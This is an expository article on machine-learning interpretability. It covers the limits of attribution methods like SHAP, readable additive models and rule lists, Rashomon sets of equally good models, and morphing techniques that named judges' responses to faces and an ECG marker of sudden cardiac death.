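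Any rule for turning attributions into answers has some probability $p$ of answering "rising" when the attribution is 0.15, so it is right with probability $p$ for F and $1-p$ for G. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. By linearity, the same problem arises in models with many inputs. For a model that sums a separate curve $g_j$ for each feature, for instance, the interventional version of SHAP gives feature $j$ the value $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$. This is the same subtraction as before, and it contains no information about the slope.

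Some later papers misstate this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem allows a method to have every property its designers wanted, but we still can't conclude from its attributions how the model behaves elsewhere.

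The theorem also leaves several ways of learning about a model open:

- If the model is linear, the attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the slope.
- For very small changes, the gradient gives the right direction. A gradient is not a complete attribution, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
- An analyst can run the model again. At $x = 0.55$, F outputs 0.9 and G outputs 0.7, which settles the matter.

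Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. This can outperform elaborate attribution methods. Partial dependence is a simple form of this approach. If the model has only one input, the partial dependence curve is the model's prediction at each value of that input.

In the paper's experiments, attribution methods also came close to random guessing. This is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than a worst-case theorem, which doesn't establish that ordinary trained models behave like F and G. The experiments don't rule out that attributions work well for other questions or for smoother models.

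Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how simple a model has to be for an explanation to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, SHAP values are uninformative. The values for one case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with it. A tree with enough tiny leaves can match those and still predict anything on a given set of other cases. This remains true when any finite number of cases are explained.

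SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. This is weak reassurance, because the definition counts any restriction, however slight, as informative. For trees of depth $K$, the proof relies on samples of more than $2^K$ cases, which is over a million at a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also reject the conclusion that explanations are useless. Someone debugging code or exploring data can check a misleading hint and move on, but a person contesting a decision may have only the explanation. They advise accompanying an explanation with information about how simple or stable the model is.

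Correlated inputs also limit how well a ranking of features can describe a model. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are collinear (so strongly correlated that the model could use either one), no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. If A and B predict an outcome equally well, one training run may produce a model that relies on A and the next a model that relies on B, so a ranking that is right about the first model is wrong about the second. They checked their central proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable. The result is stable, but it no longer describes any single model, including the one that a bank or hospital uses.

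Another option is to give inputs that always vary together credit as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. In the A and B example, both versions of SHAP give the pair a total of 0.5, whether the missing input is set independently or conditioned on the known one. They differ only in how they split that total between A and B.

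## Readable models and the problem of many equally good models

A description of an opaque model can be wrong because it is separate from the model itself. An analyst can avoid this problem by fitting a model that people can read directly. For tabular data, the usual choices are additive models, rule lists and scoring systems.

### How to read them

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

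$$f(x) = a_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

For a yes/no outcome, the sum is usually the log-odds, and $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ turns it into a probability. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is of this kind, with extra terms for some pairs of features. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model of pneumonia deaths with $a_0 = -2.2$ and three curves:

| Feature | Height of its curve |
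|---|---|
| Age | −0.8 at 40, 0 at 60, 0.9 at 80 |
| Heart rate | 0 at 80 beats a minute, 0.2 at 110, 0.5 at 130 |
| Asthma | 0 for no, −0.3 for yes |

For an 80-year-old asthmatic with a heart rate of 130, the sum is −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.1, a risk of 25%. With a heart rate of 80, the sum would be −1.6, a risk of 17%. The heart rate curve adds 0.5 for every patient at 130, whatever their age. Unlike partial dependence plots, which they resemble, these curves are the whole model, so adding them up gives the exact prediction. A doctor who distrusts the −0.3 for asthma can set it to zero, and only the predictions for asthmatics will change.

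A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, fitted to records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
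3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader stops at the first rule that applies. A 30-year-old with two prior offenses reaches the last line, so the prediction is no arrest. Each prediction comes from one rule, so the list doesn't need a vote, unlike the Pittsburgh rule sets.

The list is short because the algorithm that produced it, CORELS, minimizes the share of training cases the list misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard search problem, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most candidates without checking them, and Rudin reports that it solved this problem in under a minute.

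A scoring system uses small whole numbers that a person can add up by hand. Rudin's example predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or older.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
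|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the model is additive, with curves that are flat apart from a few steps of equal height. Doctors have long written such scoring systems by hand, but doing it well is difficult. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables before turning to RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced the example above.

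In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest as a rule of thumb that trees and rule lists suit categorical data with complicated interactions, while additive models suit continuous data in which features interact at most in pairs.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks people should use models like these for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the opaque model does. If the second model always matched the opaque one, people could use it instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about what the opaque model does for one person in ten, and someone who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

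An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation of COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

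This argument works against explanations meant to replace the model, but it is weaker against more limited descriptions. "The model never uses B" can be true of every prediction without making the model unnecessary, and a partial dependence curve correctly describes an average. The danger is that readers mistake a description of the average for an account of their own case.

Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the features are meaningful. The three-rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also leave more room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin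 and her collaborators instead entered a readable additive model, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries.

Her other reason is that people can improve a model they understand. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and fitting the model again.

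Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, approvingly quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who also says that lawmakers could require readable models, at least where they perform as well as opaque ones. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head.

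### What readability costs

The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate and that a description after the fact is good enough. The test by Selbæk and Hammer, which rebuilt predictions from explanations, puts numbers on both claims. These are the AUCs for predicting the actual outcomes, including that of a spline additive model, which builds each feature's curve from smooth pieces:

| Predictor | AUC |
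|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Spline additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Given one case of each outcome, the opaque models ranked the two in the wrong order 8.3% of the time and the additive model 10.0% of the time, about a fifth more mistakes. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin's view. Someone who describes the opaque model with SHAP keeps its extra accuracy, and the description contains almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions.

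The result doesn't answer Rudin's main objection. A person judged by the opaque model gets a decision that can depend on interactions and a description that omits them. A high average score for the description doesn't show which people it fails for. The additive model's description always matches how it makes decisions, but its AUC on these data is 0.017 lower than the opaque model's.

This result could easily be different on other datasets. Only eight of the datasets had yes/no outcomes, and they were small, with 270 to 5,404 records. Selbæk and Hammer chose datasets with mostly continuous features and excluded a credit dataset because too many of its columns were yes/no, although such columns are common in the credit and criminal records that Rudin discusses. They dropped another dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the failure dominated the averages, and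 leaving it out makes partial dependence look safer than it is.

The comparison between models is also rough. The 0.917 is an average over four types of opaque model, so an analyst who picked the best one for each dataset could probably widen the gap. But the additive model had no terms for pairs of features, and adding a few, as Caruana and colleagues did, might narrow the gap. The study didn't test rule lists or scoring systems.

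Images are a harder case for readable models. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as pixels, where no single input means much. Their alternative is a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

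### Many models for the same records

Rudin suggests that accurate readable models might be common because many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. But if the readable model is one of many good models, the others may rely on different features, which limits what anyone can learn from it.

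Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a way to measure how much good models differ. They start with a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{\text{ref}}(x), y)] + \epsilon \}$$

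For each model they calculate its model reliance on a feature. This is permutation importance in the form of a ratio:

$$\text{MR}_j(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with feature } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values, from the lowest to the highest, across the Rashomon set.

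The earlier example with inputs A and B, which agree in 80 of the 100 records, shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the outcome is now yes whenever both inputs are yes, no whenever both are no, and yes in exactly half of the 10 records with only A and half of the 10 with only B. A model that predicts yes or no will then get at least 10 records wrong, whatever it does with the mixed ones. Four models achieve this minimum:

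| The model predicts yes when | Records wrong | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is yes | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B is yes | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both are yes | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| At least one is yes | 10 | 3 | 3 |

For the first model, scrambling A raises the error from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5, and scrambling B changes nothing. For the second model, the effects are reversed. An analyst who fitted only the first model could report that A matters and B doesn't, while a colleague who fitted the second to the same records, with the same accuracy, could report the opposite. Each would have described a model correctly, but not the data. More records in the same proportions would leave all four models tied.

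Model class reliance is 1 to 5 for both A and B, so a good model can work without either feature, but not without both. Fisher and colleagues also allow a group of features to be scrambled together. Scrambling A and B together raises the error to 50% for all four models, so the range for the pair is 5 to 5. In this example, the records show that the pair matters, but not which of the two features does.

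Fisher and colleagues also used the method on COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They considered a class of flexible models that predict COMPAS scores fairly well, rather than a single approximation like ProPublica's, and asked how much any of them could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. The method was also hard to apply to complex classes such as neural networks, because nobody knew how to compute the range of reliance for them.

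### How much importance rankings vary

The number of good models differs enormously between datasets. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports 1 near-optimal decision tree for the Bank dataset, 22 for Adult, 4,800 for Churn and 3,553,370 for Jannis. These counts depend on how close to optimal a tree must be to count, and many trees could still all rely on the same features.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) tests whether the single best tree ranks features in the same order as 10,000 good trees do together. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank dataset, where the best tree's ranking was a worse guide than a random order. Using the best 100 trees raised tau to 0.89 and 0.64 respectively, so an analyst may not need all 10,000 to get a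 much steadier ranking.

Good models can also disagree completely about how important a feature is. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) examined near-optimal sparse trees for the COMPAS data, scaling importance so that each tree's top feature scores 1. Two yes/no features based on the number of prior offenses each ranged in importance from 0 to 1, so some trees ignored a feature that others relied on most. The disagreement may be smaller than these ranges suggest, because both features come from the same count and a tree can partly replace one with the other. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) also finds two correlated features that are nearly interchangeable among good sparse linear models.

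In most of the sparse trees, one of the prior-offense features had an importance near 0 or near 1. When Ewald and colleagues also considered other types of model, its importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 in most of the good models. A range from one class of models can therefore miss explanations found in another class. Ewald and colleagues also warn that a set of models can look more varied just because it includes poor predictors. On the datasets they plotted, the best sparse trees predicted new cases worse than the best models of other types.

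*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared SHAP feature rankings only for cases on which five models made the same prediction. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models but 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On census data about income, boosted trees usually ranked marital status, family relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked years of education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag the logistic regression but not the boosted trees, even for people whom both models classify the same way.

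The models' rankings disagree partly because logistic regression can't represent interactions unless someone adds them as features, so it has to spread their effects over single features. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and the tree-based models 81.8% to 82.7%, so the disagreement isn't purely between equally accurate models. Retraining boosted trees with a different random seed left the rankings unchanged, which Thackshanaramana B takes as evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement. A more likely reason is that boosted trees involve little or no randomness at their default settings, in which case changing the seed doesn't test that claim.

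The way analysts generate their models can also affect how much equally good models agree. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) studied two AutoML systems, which fit many models automatically and return the best. On 28 datasets, the near-optimal models from AutoGluon mostly agreed on at least one top feature, while those from H2O often did not. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models may arise because its neural networks used a different measure of feature importance from its other models. AutoGluon's result is also only weak evidence of agreement, since models that share one top feature can disagree about all the rest.

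Woźnica and colleagues worry about x-hacking, in which someone chooses among equally accurate models the one whose explanation suits them. For example, a lender could choose a model that attributes loan rejections to credit history over one that attributes them to income. The chosen model may be readable and its explanation accurate, so checking the explanation against the model would not reveal the problem. To detect x-hacking, an auditor would have to see the models the lender did not choose.

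Some of the disagreement between explanations comes from the explanation software rather than the models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates these two sources and finds that differences between models generally matter more on small datasets, while random choices in the SHAP calculation matter more on large ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

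### Why a curve has its shape

Even if all the good models agreed, that would only show how the recorded features are associated with the outcome. The asthma pattern was visible in the pneumonia model, but physicians had to explain it. A larger Rashomon set cannot provide an explanation that depends on something nobody recorded, because all its models use the same columns. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) treats unobserved confounding as a separate problem from the existence of many good models.

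The scoring system for arrests subtracts a point from the score of anyone released at 40 or older. Anyone can read, check and dispute that rule. But the subtraction could be the same whether older people commit fewer crimes or police stop them less often, and a parole board would need to know which is true.

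## Putting a name to the pattern a model has found

A parole board can debate whether the arrest score should subtract a point at age 40, because age is a named input. A model that uses photographs or heartbeat recordings has no such named inputs, so someone has to work out what pattern it uses and describe it in words before anyone can dispute the pattern or look for the reason behind it.

### Why pixels and waveforms defeat the usual tools

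A color photograph 256 pixels on each side is a list of 196,608 numbers. Partial dependence, permutation importance and other tools that describe a model one feature at a time can be applied to such a list, but the results are of little use. An analyst could set the pixel in row 40, column 60 to gray in every photograph and average the predictions, but the average would hardly change because one gray pixel hardly alters a picture. Shuffling that pixel's values between photographs would also barely reduce the model's accuracy, since the neighboring pixels contain nearly the same information. After testing all 196,608 inputs, the analyst might find that none of them matters, even though the model predicts well.

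In waveforms, the same column also means different things in different records. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A ten-second recording from the standard 12 channels, called leads, contains 60,000 numbers at a typical 500 readings a second. Reading 1,200 may fall on the peak of a beat in one patient and on the flat stretch between beats in the next, so a curve for reading 1,200 would average over unrelated parts of the signal.

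Attribution methods do somewhat better, because an analyst can use them to color each part of the picture or trace by its share of the prediction. The resulting saliency map shows where the model's evidence lies, but not what it is. If the area around a defendant's mouth is highlighted, the model could be responding to a smile, a beard, a split lip or a shadow. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* makes the same criticism about heartbeats, noting that a cardiologist can sketch an odd wave, while a saliency map can only mark its position.

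### From a score to a name

The usual way around the problem is to stop asking about single inputs and compare whole examples. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists, describe four stages that many such methods share:

1. Give every case $x$ a score $r(x)$, such as the model's predicted risk.
2. Build a contrast set, a collection of examples that differ in their scores and as little as possible in other ways.
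3. Show the contrast set to an interpreter, who says in words what differs.
4. Measure the named feature on held-out data and check whether it predicts the outcome.

The simplest score is the outcome itself, for example whether the judge jailed the defendant. A model's prediction usually works better, because outcomes are noisy and a prediction is meant to keep only the variation that the photograph can account for. A model can also score artificial photographs, which makes some contrast sets possible. But training the model takes many cases with known outcomes. Researchers who have plenty of text but few outcomes can start from an embedding, a pretrained map that places texts with similar content close together, and use directions on the map as scores. A single direction tends to mix several ideas, so they often add a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them into features that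 each track one idea.

The researcher can build the contrast set from real cases with the highest and lowest scores. Baron and colleagues did this in a study of child protection in Michigan, which Dell and Rambachan use as an example. Their model predicts from an investigator's notes whether the agency will open a case against a family. They grouped cases with similar risk according to the administrative records, then compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring notes within each group. Without the grouping, the two sets of notes would have differed in everything the records already contained.

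The alternative, known as morphing, is to alter one case until its score changes. This requires a generator that can produce realistic altered cases. Good ones exist for images and waveforms, but Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example for text. A researcher could ask a language model to rewrite a note so that it sounds riskier, but would have to specify what makes a note sound riskier, which is what the researcher wants to discover.

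The interpreter can be a person or a language model, and the two may notice different things in the same examples.

Whoever proposes the name, it then becomes an ordinary feature $h(x)$, equal to 1 if the case has the named property and 0 if not. The test is whether the outcome differs between the two groups on held-out data:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid h(x) = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid h(x) = 0]$$

It doesn't matter whether a name came from a lucky guess or careful inference, as long as nobody used the held-out cases to find it. The number of names tested does matter, because some will pass by chance. One method produced 3,296 candidate descriptions, of which 13 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Had all the candidates been worthless, about 165 would still have passed an uncorrected test at the usual 5% level. Picking the best performer from so many adds another bias. Its score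 on the held-out data is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the description will do on new data.

### Completeness

A name can pass this test and still cover only a sliver of what the model has found. Completeness measures how much of the model's predictive gain the named features recover:

$$C = \frac{\text{perf}(\text{named features}) - \text{perf}(\text{naive})}{\text{perf}(\text{benchmark}) - \text{perf}(\text{naive})}$$

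Here perf is any measure of accuracy on held-out data, the naive predictor is a simple baseline, and the benchmark is a flexible predictor that uses the full data. A value of 0 means the names add nothing to the baseline, and 1 means they predict as well as the benchmark.

Dell and Rambachan work through a survey by Andre and colleagues, who asked households to explain inflation in their own words and had people code the answers by hand into 479 features. Respondents' recorded characteristics explain 10.8% of the variation in the inflation they expect, and adding the hand-coded features raises this to 18.4%. Adding instead 20 concepts that a language model named gives 14.7%. With the hand-coding as the benchmark, completeness is

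$$\frac{0.147 - 0.108}{0.184 - 0.108} = \frac{0.039}{0.076} \approx 51\%$$

The 20 numerical features behind those names came from a sparse autoencoder and reach 16.7%, or about 77% of the hand-coding's gain. Turning these features into words therefore lost about a third of their gain.

Completeness depends on the benchmark. If a better predictor could get 25% out of the same answers, the 20 names would have a completeness of 27%. High completeness also doesn't prove that the names match what the model uses. In the earlier example, naming B as the pattern in a model that uses only A would recover much of the model's accuracy, because B usually has the same value as A.

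### What judges respond to in a face

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed the morphing version of this procedure in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a study of how American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, judges should base this decision on a prediction of the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network on records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

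The defendant's face predicted the judge's decision well. Depending on the measure of accuracy, the pixels account for between a quarter and nearly a half of the predictable variation in detention. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of the network's score differ by 20.4 percentage points. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that this is a finding about judges, and they don't suggest that a face reveals whether someone will commit a crime.

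To test whether the network had only rediscovered what people already know, the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and skin color, along with four traits that psychologists have long studied in reactions to faces: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Together these features explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's score, and controlling for them reduced its predictive power only a little. The researchers also paid people to look at mug shots and guess whom the judge would detain. The guesses were only modestly better than chance, and the network's score still predicted detention after controlling for them, so it seemed to reflect something people didn't know even intuitively.

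To look for the missing feature, the two economists wanted pairs of images that showed the same face and differed only in whatever affected the network's score. Showing people real mug shots with high and low scores would have been easier, but any two real faces differ in age, hair, lighting and much else, and most of those differences are unrelated to detention.

The direct way to make such a pair is to change the pixels in the direction that raises the score fastest:

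$$x' = x + \eta \, \nabla r(x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla r(x)$ gives, for every pixel, how quickly the score rises as that pixel changes, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. As Dell and Rambachan show, the result no longer looks like a face. Among all the pictures that 196,608 numbers can encode, faces make up a tiny region, and almost every direction leads out of it. This is the same trouble that partial dependence had with people two meters tall who weigh less than 50 kg, in a far larger space.

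Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second network, a generator, that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face $g(z)$. They then took the steps in the generator's list instead of in the pixels:

$$z' = z + \eta \, \nabla_z\, r(g(z))$$

The generator turns each new $z'$ into a slightly different face with a slightly higher score. As a check, the same method was applied to a network that predicts age, and the faces grew visibly older. This is reassuring, but a morph can only show differences that the generator can produce. For example, if judges respond to a small tattoo and the generator blurs tattoos away, no pair will show one.

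The naming experiment went as follows:

1. Online workers saw pairs of morphs and guessed which face had the higher predicted risk of detention. They earned money for correct guesses and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. At first they did about as well as people who guessed from real mug shots, a little above 50%. They improved quickly and reached nearly 70%.
3. At the end they described in their own words what distinguished the faces. A sizable share named the same thing, that the low-risk faces looked tidier and better groomed.
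4. A separate group of people, who had no part in the naming, rated real mug shots for how well-groomed the defendant looked. The ratings correlated with the network's scores.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with new morphs that varied in risk but not in grooming, so the workers had to find another difference. The workers consistently described the low-risk faces as wider, rounder or puffier, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

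On held-out photographs, both features predicted what judges had done:

| Comparison | Difference in detention rate |
|---|---|
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 points |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Violent and nonviolent arrests | 4.8 points |

Since judges detained a little under a quarter of defendants overall, 5.5 points is a large gap. The last row slightly overstates the importance of the two features, because it compares only the top and bottom quarters of defendants, whereas the comparison by type of arrest includes everyone. Even so, few people would have guessed that the gap for grooming would be comparable to the gap for violence. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see such cases constantly, didn't know of either feature.

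Most of what the network found still has no name. The two new features and the previously known ones together explain 27% of the variation in its score. This figure measures how well the named features reproduce the network's predictions, while completeness as defined above measures how much of its accuracy they recover, but Dell and Rambachan treat the two as equivalent. The known features alone explain 22.3%, so two rounds of morphing added only about five percentage points. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that each new feature explains far more of the score than any known variable except gender, so the small gain suggests that grooming and heaviness overlap a good deal with things like gender and attractiveness. The method allows more rounds, but nobody knows how many of the remaining differences people could see or describe.

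### The inkblot problem

If the two economists had studied the morphs themselves and come up with "well-groomed", nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them. People readily find meaning in ambiguous pictures, and researchers who have spent years thinking about judges already have plenty of ideas of their own. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblots that psychologists ask patients to describe.

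As a safeguard, the researchers had people outside the project examine the morphs, under conditions that another team could repeat. The guessing game is the cleverest part because it tests for a visible pattern without relying on anyone's choice of words. With feedback, participants learned to tell high-risk faces from low-risk ones with nearly 70% accuracy. They could not have done so if the pairs had no consistent visible difference.

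The workers' descriptions need separate evidence, because a worker could learn to guess well from how the eyes are set and then, when asked, write "tidier". Agreement among the workers makes this less likely, but they could agree because they share a stereotype about what a criminal looks like. The independent ratings are a stronger check. If the workers had only imagined the feature they named, there would be no reason to expect its ratings to correlate with the network's scores on real photographs.

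A correlation between the ratings and the scores still doesn't prove that judges respond to grooming, because well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that also sway a judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that neither grooming nor heavy-facedness appears to stand in for substance abuse, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which participants acting as judges saw a criminal record and a mug shot that a computer had randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the morphing was random, it must have caused the difference. But the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the question of what causes real judges' decisions to later work.

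### A sign of sudden death in the heartbeat

Mullainathan later joined the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three others to apply morphing to the heart in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer, 2026), which *Nature* published in June 2026. Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, often through a chaotic heart rhythm that an implanted defibrillator could have stopped with a shock. Doctors decide who gets a defibrillator mainly from an ultrasound measurement called left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the test, and most implanted defibrillators never fire.

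The team had over 440,000 ECGs, linked to death certificates, from one Swedish region. They trained a standard type of image network, adapted to waveforms, to predict sudden death within a year. Such deaths followed only about one ECG in 200, so to get more out of the data they also trained the model on related tasks, such as predicting a low LVEF and distinguishing sudden deaths from other deaths.

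The team took unusual care with held-out data. At first they used 60% of the records, half for training and half for testing, and left the other 40% locked. Obermeyer told *Nature*'s editors that if the paper moved forward, the team would retrain the model on the full 60%, freeze it and run it on the locked portion. He acknowledged that the editors might change their minds after seeing the result. The published figures come from that locked portion, which contains 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients. According to Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026), the AUC was 0.872, up from 0.837 in the version the reviewers had read.

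| Group | Share of the sample | Sudden deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the ECG model | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Low LVEF | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The two groups hardly overlap, as 86.1% of the patients in the model's high-risk group had no known low LVEF. Ultrasound had not cleared them all, since in the reviewers' version about two-thirds of the high-risk ECGs without a low LVEF came from patients with no ultrasound on record. But the model also found a group with a measured, normal LVEF whose yearly rate of sudden death was 6.4%, higher than the rate among patients with a low LVEF.

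The high-risk group still leaves out many of the people who will die suddenly. In the reviewers' version, it contained about a fifth of the sudden deaths, roughly as many as the low-LVEF group did.

The team also tested the model abroad without retraining it. In a large American health system, it predicted ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, fast rhythms that can lead to sudden death, with an AUC of 0.822. Of the 2.2% of ECGs rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by such a rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs. In a Taiwanese hospital registry, the model distinguished patients who later had cardiac arrests caused by a faulty rhythm from those who didn't, with an AUC of 0.767.

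### Morphing a heartbeat

A model with this record might be useful in a clinic even if nobody knew what pattern it had found. To identify the pattern, the team built a generator of realistic heartbeats and connected it to the predictor, as Ludwig and Mullainathan had done with faces. *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, describes the result as a movie. The movie starts with a low-risk patient's heartbeat and changes it in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted risk.

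Some of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, such as a leftward tilt in the overall direction of the heart's current, which doctors call left axis deviation. Like the aging faces, these changes showed that the method could find signs that doctors already understood.

One change, in the QRS complex, had not been described before. The QRS complex is the tallest spike in a heartbeat's trace and marks the spread of current through the heart's lower chambers. In lead aVL, the low-risk spike falls steeply, dips below the baseline and returns to it, while the high-risk spike falls slowly and never dips below it. In their slides *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, Obermeyer and Gossen call the high-risk shape a slurred downstroke and say that the signal "peters out". They add that it is pretty obvious once someone has pointed it out.

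To test the slur on other records, the team turned it into numbers. They used the change in voltage from one reading to the next, called the first difference, and the change in those changes, called the second difference. With invented readings in millivolts, the calculation looks like this:

| | Readings | First differences | Second differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp ending | 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0 | −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
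| Slurred ending | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Both kinds of difference are smaller in the slurred beat. In real ECGs from Sweden, Taiwan and California, low values predicted sudden death or dangerous rhythms.

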